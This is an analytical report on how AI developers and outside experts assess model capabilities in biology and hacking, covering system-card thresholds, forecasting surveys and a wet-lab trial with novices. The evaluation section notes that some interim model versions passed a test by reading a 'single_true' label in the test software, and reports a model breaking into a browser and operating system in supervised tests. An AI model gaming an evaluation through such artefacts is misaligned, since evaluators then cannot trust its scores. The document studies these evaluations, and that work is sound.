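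All of OpenAI's warnings in the table came true within a few months, as did Anthropic's first. This is weaker evidence of forecasting skill than it seems, because a developer usually has the next model in training when it issues a warning and can see early results that nobody else can. The August 2026 warning described tests that OpenAI had run on Astra over "the past few days", so it was closer to an early report of results than to a forecast. The developer also decides whether its own warning comes true. Once it has announced that the next model may be dangerous and built the safeguards, turning them on takes little effort and leaving them off would be hard to defend.

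Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning level for hacking, meaning that a later version might reach the full threshold within months. That August it said that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the early-warning level for CBRN. In November it judged that the more capable Gemini 3 Pro had reached neither full threshold. A developer's warning can therefore come early, at least where the company separates the warning from the threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI tend to combine the two, because they activate safeguards when they can't rule out that a model has an ability.

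All these warnings also leave little time to act. In 2023 Amodei gave senators two to three years' warning, though he derived the figure loosely, and companies that say a threshold is near give one to three months. Those few months are enough to install filters and strengthen security, but few governments could pass a law or change laboratory rules that quickly.

### How OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra

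OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the testing and safety report published with the model, shows how a company turns test scores into a rating. To check whether the model had reached the High level in biology, OpenAI ran four tests with questions about laboratory problems. It assumed that practical skill and troubleshooting are among the main obstacles for novices. It set the threshold for three of the tests at roughly the score of an expert who beats 80% of other experts. For the fourth, a multiple-choice test on tacit knowledge, it used the consensus answer of a group of experts.

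| Test | Questions | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published procedures | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed three of the four tests, but its pass on the tacit-knowledge test depends on how OpenAI scored refusals. Because the model declines some dangerous questions that it may be able to answer, OpenAI counts each refusal as correct, which gives an upper bound. This raised Astra's score from 38 out of 60 to 54. Astra would probably have passed if it had answered every question. It got 38 of the 44 questions it answered right (86%), and needed only 10 of the other 16 to reach the threshold. This assumes that the questions it refused were about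 as hard for it as the rest.

More seriously, OpenAI thinks two of the tests Astra passed, on tacit knowledge and on unpublished procedures, may be saturated, meaning that models do so well on them that a higher score no longer distinguishes a stronger model from a weaker one. Astra's score on tacit knowledge was similar to those of its predecessors. Without these two tests, Astra has one pass and one fail. Even perfect scores would show only that the model can answer questions like an expert, not that a novice could use the answers in a laboratory. OpenAI therefore treated Astra as High "precautionarily", and added that laboratory studies with people might eventually lead it to change that classification.

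The tests for the Critical level had different faults. In one of the two tests OpenAI was retiring, the model had to find the working proteins among five candidates and was not told that only one worked. Some interim versions of the model inferred this from a label in the test software containing the phrase "single_true". The other test graded designs against another AI system's predictions, so a model could score well by reproducing that system's mistakes.

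The three replacements and the one test that OpenAI kept require the model to predict the results of laboratory experiments. Astra scored below the threshold on all four. On the older test, it scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600, almost exactly the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found it hard to decide what score should count as dangerous on the three new tests. It set provisional thresholds after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and expects to revise them.

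For hacking, OpenAI had retired the tests it once used for the High level, including its capture-the-flag exercises, because models had become too good at them. Astra scored 100% on one of the newer public tests, even at its lowest reasoning setting. That score may be inflated, because in at least one task the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given and succeeded by recalling another from its training data. But OpenAI did not have to rely on such scores, because its security experts also tested Astra on widely used, well-defended software in a laboratory. They gave it the source code and a goal, then supervised without offering any ideas. Astra broke into a web browser after 29 hours. The experts noticed that this copy lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. It also broke the defences of an operating system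 within 12 hours.

This explains why OpenAI could say that Astra "meets" the Critical level for hacking but could only take precautions in biology. Testers can watch a model break into a real browser on a computer they control, which is very close to the attack they fear. Biological ratings have to rely on proxies, so they will probably stay precautionary for longer, even if biological ability is advancing at a similar pace.

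### Companies as their own examiners

In each of these cases the company wrote the threshold, chose the tests and announced the result. A company can gain from an alarming result because it advertises a powerful product. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as having the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world in the same announcement that explained why most people could not use it. A company can also gain from a reassuring result, because filters cost money and block some legitimate work. Anthropic said that the filters on Fable 5 triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, sometimes on harmless requests, and a finding that a model had reached CB-2 would oblige it to extend its filters to more uses. Because these incentives conflict, it is not safe to assume that company ratings are always biased towards alarm or always towards calm.

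Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of Anthropic's November tests, called assessments of whether a model is dangerous ultimately "a function of vibes". Anthropic gathers a great deal of data, the scores rise a little with each model, and the company then decides whether they have risen enough. In the latest tests, no plan that experts wrote with Mythos 5.2 scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but Anthropic had not stated what score would have triggered CB-2. Mowshowitz agreed with the verdict and thought that most of these decisions had turned out well, but worried that a method built on small comparisons with the previous model might miss the model that was finally dangerous.

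OpenAI's numerical thresholds answer part of this criticism because readers can see which scores fell short. But the thresholds don't constrain the company much. Three of the four tests that kept Astra below Critical in biology were new in that system card, and OpenAI published their provisional thresholds along with the results.

Anthropic largely accepts the general point. It says in its policy that outside bodies should ultimately decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether the case is good enough. For now, it argues for flexible judgement, because nobody can yet specify in detail which tests would prove that a model has passed a threshold. It publishes regular risk reports, shows the unredacted versions to at least 200 employees, and bars outside reviewers who have a financial interest in the company. However, the policy requires an outside review only when a report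 is heavily redacted and covers a model that has passed the threshold for automating AI research. A finding about weapons therefore doesn't trigger one, although the trust that helps oversee Anthropic can ask for a review at any time. OpenAI said it announced its concerns about Astra early because the public and security researchers should know of a possible shift in capabilities.

Self-reporting sometimes reveals embarrassing facts. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* drew on the company's own risk report of August 2026, which disclosed that the filters had been missing from these chats for eleven months. Safeguards can still have gaps long after a company announces them.

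Outside evaluators have mostly added details that complicate the companies' own judgments. SecureBio tested Astra's biological skills before release and recorded its highest scores yet on two sets of virology questions. On two other tests, Astra did about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol or somewhat worse. But when SecureBio asked the models to rebuild biological AI tools from published papers, a version of Astra without refusals reached 83% of the published performance, up from 69% for its predecessor. Most of that progress did not show up in the question-and-answer scores.

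The security company Irregular tested Astra's hacking ability. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The threshold for a Critical rating refers to "many hardened" systems, so on Irregular's results alone, the rating looks slightly premature. OpenAI's own evidence of success against hardened software came mainly from one browser and one operating system, and OpenAI and Irregular may have meant different things by "hardened".

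MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* used public evidence to examine Anthropic's verdict on CB-2. It pointed out that the verdict depended heavily on exercises with human participants, and that the newest automated test for this threshold dated from May 2026, three months and several models earlier. These exercises are slow and expensive, so a company that releases a new model every month or two will find it hard to repeat them properly each time. MCNAIR did not have access to Mythos 5.1. SecureBio and Irregular did have access to Astra, but OpenAI still decided what their results meant for Astra's rating.

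## How accurate were expert forecasts about AI and biology?

AI companies issued their warnings a few months ahead, based on private test results. Outside experts tried to forecast further ahead with less information. In the largest survey of its kind, the median respondent thought that no AI model would match a top team of virologists on a hard test of laboratory problem-solving until after 2030. A model did so about two months after the survey closed. The experts had also said that such a result would make a deadly epidemic about five times as likely, but a later panel that answered nearly the same question estimated the risk to be no higher than before.

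### Forty-six experts and a rare event

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, according to TIME, and the results came out in July. The main question was how likely people were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. That is broader than terrorism, since in a later survey with nearly the same question, the organisers counted laboratory accidents as well as deliberate releases.

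The experts surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories, think-tank researchers and people who had attended the main workshops on AI and biosecurity. Of these experts, 78% had a doctorate and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory work. Recruiting at such workshops may have favoured people who already took the biosecurity risks of AI seriously.

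The median expert put the risk at 0.3%. Respondents then considered 13 scenarios in which AI had reached a stated ability by early 2026, and re-estimated the 2028 risk for each.

| What the experts assumed | Median yearly risk | Average wait at that risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular (the baseline) | 0.3% | 333 years |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the test | 1.5% | 67 years |
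| AI enables half of non-experts to make a specified virus | 1.25% | 80 years |
| The same, with safeguards and DNA screening | 0.4% | 250 years |

Superforecasters gave similar answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute described the increase across both groups as two- to fivefold. Because each epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people, a rise in annual risk from 0.3% to 1.5% means at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year.

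The last row assumes that developers of frontier models keep the parameters private and defend the models against jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's refusals. It also assumes that major economies require companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar molecules to screen their customers and orders. Together these measures would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. But the conditions behind the 0.4% figure did not exist when the study came out. TIME noted that the law did not yet require those companies to screen orders, and anyone could download capable open-weight models.

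One would expect the median risk in the table's third row to be much higher than in the second, because half of all non-experts actually being able to make a virus would seem far more alarming than a high score on a written test. Instead, it is slightly lower, at 1.25% compared with 1.5%. That gap could easily be noise in a panel of 46, but the lack of a large increase is still surprising. Respondents may have been expressing a general sense that AI has become dangerous and giving roughly the same number each time.

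Experts also disagreed widely in the later survey, which *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes. The middle half of its 77 respondents gave answers between 0.005% and 1% a year, or between one epidemic in 20,000 years and one in 100. That 200-fold range is much larger than the fivefold change in the median.

### A date missed by more than five years

The test was the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio built with researchers from the Center for AI Safety, the MIT Media Lab and the Brazilian university UFABC. Its questions cover problems that come up in virology experiments and how to solve them. For comparison, the researchers gave virologists questions only in areas they had named as their strengths. Even so, the virologists averaged 22.1%, according to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. OpenAI's model o3 scored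 43.8% on the whole test, and it outscored 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered.

The forecasters' question required a model to match the best of five teams of virologists, which is harder than matching the average virologist. Williams and colleagues worked with SecureBio to measure how well such teams do, and found that o3 had already reached that level. The Forecasting Research Institute's comparison with the teams uses scores from April 2025, and OECD's *AI Outperforms Virologists, Raising Bioweapon Concerns* (2025), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, dates the news of the virology results to 22 April of that year.

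If "after 2030" means January 2031 at the earliest, the median respondent was wrong by at least five years and eight months. A forecast of the start of 2030 would have been wrong by four years and eight months. Most experts expected the abilities in the survey to arrive between 2030 and 2040, so a few may have been wrong by well over a decade. Respondents expected to wait about six years or more, but the wait was two to four months. The Institute described AI as "outperforming" the best team in one place and o3 as "matching" it in another. If the test is outperforming, the first AI to pass might have come a model or two after o3, which would make little difference to an error of five years.

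The forecasters had some excuse, because they had not seen the models' test scores. SecureBio says that models began to beat virologists in February 2024, ten months before the survey opened, but it published its results only in April 2025. Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, an author of the survey paper, was testing models without the forecasters' knowledge while they answered the survey.

Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025. On the text-only part of the virology test, the best score rose more than fourfold over those 29 months, ending with o3 at twice the experts' score. If progress was steady, scores doubled about every 14 months and models would have matched the experts around February 2024, which fits SecureBio's date.

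Much of the error therefore came from misjudging what AI could already do. Someone who believes AI is still well behind the average virologist, when it has been ahead for a year, will naturally expect it to take a long time to match the best team. The panel probably made a second mistake of this kind, because the Institute thinks models had already met another of its conditions, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

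### The same mistake in 2022

An older set of forecasts shows that the panel's error on one test was not just bad luck. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, ending the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 89 superforecasters and 80 experts who took part made forecasts about threats to humanity, wrote down their reasons and tried to change each other's minds.

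Fourteen of its 172 questions concerned biology. Some asked about deaths from biological weapons, with separate questions for states and non-state actors and for attacks killing 1,000 and 100,000 people. Others asked about laboratory leaks, weapons programmes, and the chance that an engineered pathogen would kill over 1% of humanity within a five-year period. None asked about AI helping an attacker. The organisers asked about even worse catastrophes only in separate surveys with no written reasons, because they feared discussion might produce dangerous ideas.

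The groups were far apart on those worst cases. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, the median superforecaster gave a 0.8% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the median biorisk expert gave 3%. For human extinction, the figures were 0.01% and 1%, a hundredfold difference. Opinions also varied within each group. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) examines the question about a pathogen killing over 1% of people. The median biorisk expert gave a 10.25% chance, or about 0.14% a year if spread evenly to 2100. About nine in ten superforecasters gave a lower figure, and around a tenth of all superforecasters gave practically zero.

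These experts were a small and unusual sample. Only 14 people counted as biorisk experts, eight of them graduate students, and seven completed the final survey. The organisers had recruited partly through groups concerned with human extinction. Williams also points out that the experts saw much more danger overall than the superforecasters did, even though the two groups gave fairly similar answers about particular routes to disaster, such as weapons and laboratory leaks. Either some people's answers were inconsistent, or the experts had in mind a route nobody asked about, such as an AI releasing a pathogen itself.

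The forecasters' written arguments were mostly about history and motive. No non-state actor was even suspected of having killed 1,000 people with a biological weapon, so most teams started from a rate of zero. Many doubted that anyone would choose a weapon so costly and hard to aim. But most teams also expected technology to make pathogens easier to create, which would let more people do it. Experts have sometimes been less restrained. In a 2005 survey that Righetti cites, they put the chance of a CBRN attack within five years at 50%.

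By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group had given to what happened in AI.

| What AI achieved by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
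| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. Both groups were too optimistic about cheap green hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than simple rules that assumed no change or a continuation of current trends. The median of all the forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still did not beat extrapolating current trends. This casts some doubt on the virology forecast, because a trend existed that the forecasters could not see.

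The check is much weaker evidence of how accurate forecasts of attacks are. Several of the resolved questions concerned rare events that did not happen, so anyone who gave them a low probability scored well. The Institute also found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the short-run questions and their beliefs about long-run risk. The 2025 panel's mistake about the date is therefore a poor guide to whether its estimates of 0.3% and 1.5% were too high or too low.

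### What follows once the condition is met

Once a model had passed the test, the panel's conditional figure of 1.5% should have replaced its baseline of 0.3%, provided that nothing else relevant had changed. The baseline also shows how unlikely an early pass had seemed. If a forecaster gave early success a probability *q*, and put the risk without it at *r*, then

0.3% = 1.5% × *q* + *r* × (1 − *q*).

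Since *r* cannot be negative, *q* was at most 20%. If *r* was 0.25%, *q* was only 4%. This calculation holds for one consistent forecaster, but a group's medians need not follow it exactly. The low baseline thus depended on AI being unlikely to pass so soon, which the panel got wrong. TIME accordingly reported that AI could now make human-caused pandemics five times more likely.

Parry and colleagues' panel did not draw that conclusion. They answered at least four months after the news about o3, and their median estimate for 2028 was still 0.3%. If anything, it should have been higher, because their question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage without killing 100,000 people. Sixty-five of them answered again three months later, when they knew that AI had not helped novices finish the core tasks in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial. Twenty-six lowered their estimate,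 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%.

One possible reason is that this was a different panel, which could have started out less worried and raised its estimate to 0.3%. The Institute told TIME it planned to return to the original experts, which would show whether individuals had changed their minds. Safeguards may also explain some of it, since Anthropic and OpenAI had both switched on stronger protections by July 2025. The first panel thought such protections could remove most of the added risk, but only if combined with closed models and compulsory screening.

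The respondents may also have stopped believing the 1.5% estimate, which can be reasonable. A forecaster who expects AI to match a top team on the test in 2031 will probably picture a 2031 model with many other abilities useful to a scientist. If a 2025 model passes without those abilities, the forecaster learns both that a model has passed and that the test was easier than it seemed.

Suppose a respondent thought that any model able to pass the test would have an 80% chance of being a good laboratory coach, and put the yearly risk at 1.8% with such a coach and 0.3% without one. The respondent's estimate if models pass would be 0.8 × 1.8% + 0.2 × 0.3% = 1.5%. Models then pass the test, but novices who use them do no better in a laboratory. If the respondent lowers the chance that the models are good coaches to 20%, the estimate falls to 0.6%, which is still twice the risk without a good coach.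 This revision is consistent with the rules of probability.

But a respondent who doesn't want to admit that the danger has grown can also decide, after the fact, that the condition was too easy. That claim is more convincing when the respondent can point to new evidence. Forecasters who revised their estimates after the laboratory trial had such evidence, but the trial's results were not yet out when Parry and colleagues' panel first answered 0.3%.

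Forecasts that depend on practical skill seem to have held up better. The first panel put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a virus. Parry and colleagues' panel put it at 1.3% if half of the novices in a repeated laboratory trial succeeded at the core tasks. Their median was 0.7% if a quarter succeeded with AI and 5% without it, so these respondents adjusted their answers to the size of the effect. Righetti's reviewers, six experts and five superforecasters, considered only epidemics caused by lone wolves. Their median rose from 0.1% to 0.6% a year if AI could coach both the laboratory work and the planning. The surveys overlap in their organisers and perhaps in their respondents, so they are not fully independent. But nothing in them suggests that forecasters have stopped expecting a higher risk if AI teaches people to do the work.

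### Was the test ever a good alarm?

Some critics would say the first panel should not have treated a written test as a sign of danger at all. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) had already argued that access to biological knowledge is only one part of the chain that leads to harm. Justen, whose own results were among the most striking, warned in a post on *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* that most such tests measure "what models know, not what they can do".

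The virologists' scores support this. They averaged 22.1% on questions in their own fields but can presumably still run their experiments, so the score must be measuring something other than the ability to do the work. A written question also makes the task easier for the model, because someone has already noticed that the experiment failed and described it in the right terms, whereas a novice at a bench has to do both alone. Models had already beaten the experts on the test before Hong and colleagues' novices failed to benefit in the laboratory.

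But "never a good sign" goes too far. According to TIME, specialists had long regarded troubleshooting as one of the main obstacles for a terrorist group. The experts in the survey may have been wrong, but they gave their higher risk estimate before anyone told them that a model had passed, so they weren't reacting to the result. Zhang and colleagues also found that a model's answers can make people more capable, at least at work done on a computer.

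AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* makes the strongest claim for the test. It argues that risk has been low partly because only a few hundred virologists come from the top programmes, and that the chance of a deliberate release would grow "by orders of magnitude" if hundreds of millions of people had their skills. That would be roughly a millionfold increase in the number of skilled people. The experts forecast a fivefold increase in risk, which implies that they discounted the increase in people very heavily. They were right to, because a model that answers like a virologist doesn't give its users a virologist's practical laboratory skills, and almost none of those users want to start an epidemic.

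A low score on the test was good evidence of safety, because a model that cannot identify why an experiment failed would give poor guidance to someone carrying one out. A high score removes that reassurance but doesn't show that the danger has arrived. AI companies use such results in much this way when they add safeguards because they can no longer rule out a risk. However, the test is now of little use for predicting when the danger will arrive, since models passed the experts' level in 2024 and the best team's in 2025.

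The forecast of when AI would pass was still wrong, whatever a pass meant. But experts seem to have made opposite mistakes about test scores and laboratory work. They expected high test scores years too late, but they overestimated how many novices would complete the laboratory trial's core tasks with AI. The median forecast collected by Parry and colleagues was 27%, and the true figure was about 5%.

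## How much does AI help people in biology experiments?

The forecasters who overestimated AI's value in the laboratory were predicting the result of a trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that tests what AI can do in biology. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people around Boston with almost no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to work through five tasks. Together, the tasks imitated the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. The trial was the largest public one of its kind when its results came out in February 2026. Earlier hands-on studies had been short or had included ten people at most.

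### Eight weeks in the laboratory

The study randomly assigned 77 participants to a group with AI and 76 to a group with only the internet. Everyone came in for four hours a day, five days a week. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. Network blocks kept the internet-only group from using chatbots or seeing the AI summaries that appear above search results. Both groups got a fully equipped laboratory, safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions on how to reach it or which of the many supplies to use. They could not ask another person for help. Four in five participants were undergraduates, and half were from biological fields.

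The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, paid for part of the trial, which could make readers doubt a reassuring result. But Hong and colleagues registered their main question in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The trial's main question was how many people would complete three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Nine people did, four with AI and five without, though some summaries of the trial wrongly state that nobody did.

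| Task | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 81.8% | 77.6% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Growing human cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18.2% | 11.8% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10.4% | 6.6% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| **All three core tasks** | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

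The internet group's lead on the core tasks means very little, because the order would have reversed if one more person in the AI group and one fewer in the internet group had finished. People with AI did better on four of the five separate tasks, but every interval in the table includes 1, the value for no effect.

Growing cells was the task in which AI came closest to showing a clear benefit. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without it, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.025). This comparison deserves less weight than the ones in the table because it excludes people after random assignment and because Hong and colleagues ran several such tests without correcting for multiple comparisons. People with AI also succeeded at this task about six days sooner.

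Counting only the people who finished a task ignores those who got most of the way, so Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. At 21 of these steps, more people in the AI group than in the control group had got past. The 22 comparisons largely count the same people again, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, so this result is less decisive than it sounds. A statistical model that used only the furthest step each person reached estimated an 81% to 96% probability that AI helped, depending on the task.

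Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks in a second statistical model, and estimated that AI made people 1.32 times as likely to complete the core tasks, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. Counting only the nine finishers gives a ratio of 0.79. The pooled estimate uses more of the evidence, but they chose this analysis only after the trial.

Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model.

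### What the forecasters had expected

Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many people in each group would complete the core tasks.

| Median forecast | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| **Actual result** | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. Virologists did worst, mainly because they overestimated how many beginners would manage the work without AI. Perhaps people who do such work every day forget how hard it once was. The virologists don't seem to have thought more highly of AI, since their medians with and without it were ten points apart, compared with eight for the superforecasters. With only 17 virologists, the differences between the groups were not statistically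 significant, although the order stayed the same in over three-quarters of simulated resamples.

The trial's designers had been even less accurate about AI. Based on pilot simulations, they had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it.

After seeing the result, the forecasters sharply lowered their estimates of how many novices could make a virus from start to finish, but their median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell only slightly. Among the 15 most accurate forecasters, none of whom was a virologist, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. The risk estimate probably changed little because the forecasters thought most of the risk came from laboratory accidents and skilled people, not from novices with chatbots.

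The forecasters also agreed more closely the second time. Parry and colleagues see this as a sign that the trial helped build consensus. But by then the forecasters had also seen one another's answers, so some may simply have moved towards the group.

### What the trial can and cannot rule out

Because so few people finished, the trial was much less sensitive than its designers had intended. If AI had raised success on the core tasks from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have had a 36% chance of detecting the increase. For a rise to about 17%, the chance would have been 73%.

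The trial can still rule out a very large effect. The 95% interval for the difference between the groups runs from 9.9 percentage points worse with AI to 6.9 points better. This excludes the 15-point gain implied by the forecasters' medians, the gain of almost 22 points in the trial's own plan, and the 10-point gain that Righetti set as a standard, though for a somewhat different test. But the interval includes a doubling, from 6.6% to 13.2%. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* draws the suitably modest conclusion that the result "gives us some confidence there was not a large effect".

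A trial of this size would almost certainly miss the tenfold gain that Righetti imagined for the general public, from a 0.1% success rate to 1%. At a 1% rate, a group of 77 people with AI would most likely have one success or none. Researchers would need roughly 1,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The trial was also easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Participants did not have to buy equipment, find materials or set up a laboratory, and they did each task separately without joining the results together, so even the nine who finished had not shown that they could carry out a whole project. But a determined attacker could work more than four hours a day, continue after eight weeks and ask other people for advice. If AI mainly helps people get through the early steps sooner, as the data on partial progress suggest, some people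 in the AI group who did not finish might have done so given more time.

Righetti, a senior author of the trial, wrote in a post for METR (2026) that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect. Righetti nevertheless considers the result good evidence that the risk in mid-2025 was lower than most experts had inferred from test scores. Righetti also values the trial for showing how well novices do without AI, which specialists had disagreed about for years. This finding may stay useful for longer than the first, because it does not go out of date with each new model.

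### A much larger gain on the computer

Zhang and colleagues used AI models from the same period and found a far larger effect, but their participants did no laboratory work. They answered difficult biology questions or wrote software for biological problems, and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. They did better with AI on seven of the eight sets of tasks.

Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to a little over 17% with it, or roughly three and a half times. The headline result, that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, is actually an odds ratio, which is the odds of a right answer with AI divided by the odds without it. The gain is still large, and even the bottom of the 95% interval, an odds ratio of 2.63, would be substantial.

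On a test about human pathogens, novices scored 41.3% with AI and 10.4% without it, while experts who had the internet but no AI scored 31.0%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, which may have made the novices look better by comparison. On a molecular biology test, novices with AI scored 25.3%, below the experts' 32.5%. The best AI model working alone scored 49.2% on that test, so the novices would have scored much higher if they had used its answers unchanged. AI alone outscored novices with AI on most of the tests where Zhang and colleagues could compare them.

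In the one set of tasks where AI did not help, both groups had received the scientific paper that the problem was based on. People with AI scored 53.4% and people without it 58.2%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI's advantage disappeared because nobody had to search for the right source. If so, much of AI's value on the other tasks came from finding information. However, Zhang and colleagues also accidentally left out part of the instructions for these tasks, so the result is weak evidence.

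Another limitation of the study is that its 57 participants were split between two kinds of task. Ten people from subjects such as English and philosophy took the written tests, alternating between questions with and without AI. The other 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, did the long computing tasks, usually one each.

Earlier computer-based studies did not always find an effect. OpenAI's trial with GPT-4 in 2024 found no statistically significant gain. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review published in September 2026, describes a RAND exercise in which people playing attackers produced plans that were no more viable with AI than without it. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the studies also measured different things. AI can more easily raise someone's score on questions with known answers than turn a bad attack plan into one that a specialist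 thinks would work.

### Why the gain did not carry over to the laboratory

The usual explanation is tacit knowledge, such as knowing by feel how to handle cells or by sight which ones are healthy. YouTube's popularity with both groups fits this explanation, since a video can show movements that are hard to describe in text.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that “tacit knowledge” lumps together skills of very different difficulty. People can learn manual techniques in days with a supervisor, or in weeks without one. Learning to recognise common failures takes weeks to months, and diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years of experience. They think this expert judgement is a real barrier for novices, but that the simplest route to misuse requires only the basic skills.

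They argue that basic skills are easy to acquire, citing the 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences that US universities awarded in 2022 and the about 7,500 students who enter an annual competition to engineer biological systems. These figures show that the skills are common, but are weaker evidence that someone working alone could learn them, because most of those students had teachers.

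Active Site's participants had no teachers, and their results partly support Jia and colleagues. The typical participant learned to measure liquids to the required accuracy within two or three days. More than half of those without AI grew cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. AI came closest to a clear benefit on this task, where it should have helped least if a lack of hands-on skill were the whole problem. It did not help at all with assembling DNA, a task that begins with a puzzle on a computer.

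Rodriguez and colleagues looked into that puzzle. Participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set and then the right method for joining them. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people with AI who requested materials as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of them succeeded, so most seemed to have failed at the physical work. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of which were right. When Rodriguez and colleagues checked the laboratory notebooks, they found that 27 of the 60 had used the wrong pieces in their last attempt and four more had used the wrong method. Only the remaining 29 could have succeeded, and 12 of them (41%) did.

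If better advice had led all 60 to start with the right pieces and method, and 41% of them had succeeded, roughly 25 of the 77 people with AI would have assembled the DNA. That is 32%, compared with the actual 16% and with 18% in the internet group. The estimate is probably too high, because the people who got past a bad recommendation may have been better in the laboratory. But even half of that improvement would have put the AI group ahead of the internet group.

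The way people used the models may be part of the reason AI didn't help more. Participants sent an average of 23 messages a day, but 40% of those with AI never uploaded a photograph. A picture of a failed experiment is often the quickest way to explain it. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI beforehand. Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants had experience of testing AI models, which may be one reason they got more out of them.

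Practice using AI might not have been enough on its own, since people who used it more were not significantly better at growing cells. Novices also lack the knowledge to notice when an AI's answer is wrong.

It is hard to tell how much bad advice and how much unskilled users explain the trial's results, because a vague question often produces a wrong answer. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models of mid-2025 handled poorly written questions much worse than those of 2026 do. If they are right, some of the users' apparent limitations in the trial were limitations of the models, and these have already shrunk.

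### Whether newer models would change the result

The trial tested AI that was already out of date when the results appeared. Four frontier models came out while it was running, and participants got GPT-5 with only about two weeks left. According to METR, the trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four over a year, whereas AI companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release. Righetti therefore proposes running large trials about twice a year, separately from the release of any one model, and using them to check whether the quicker written tests are still informative. This would work only for models that a company can restrict after release, because nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

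After seeing the 2025 result, Parry and colleagues' forecasters predicted the results of repeating the trial with newer AI. Their median forecast was that 7% of people with AI would complete the core tasks in 2026, and 11% in 2030. If the internet group's success rate stayed at 6.6%, AI would provide almost no benefit in 2026, and people with AI would be about 1.7 times as likely to succeed as the internet group in 2030.

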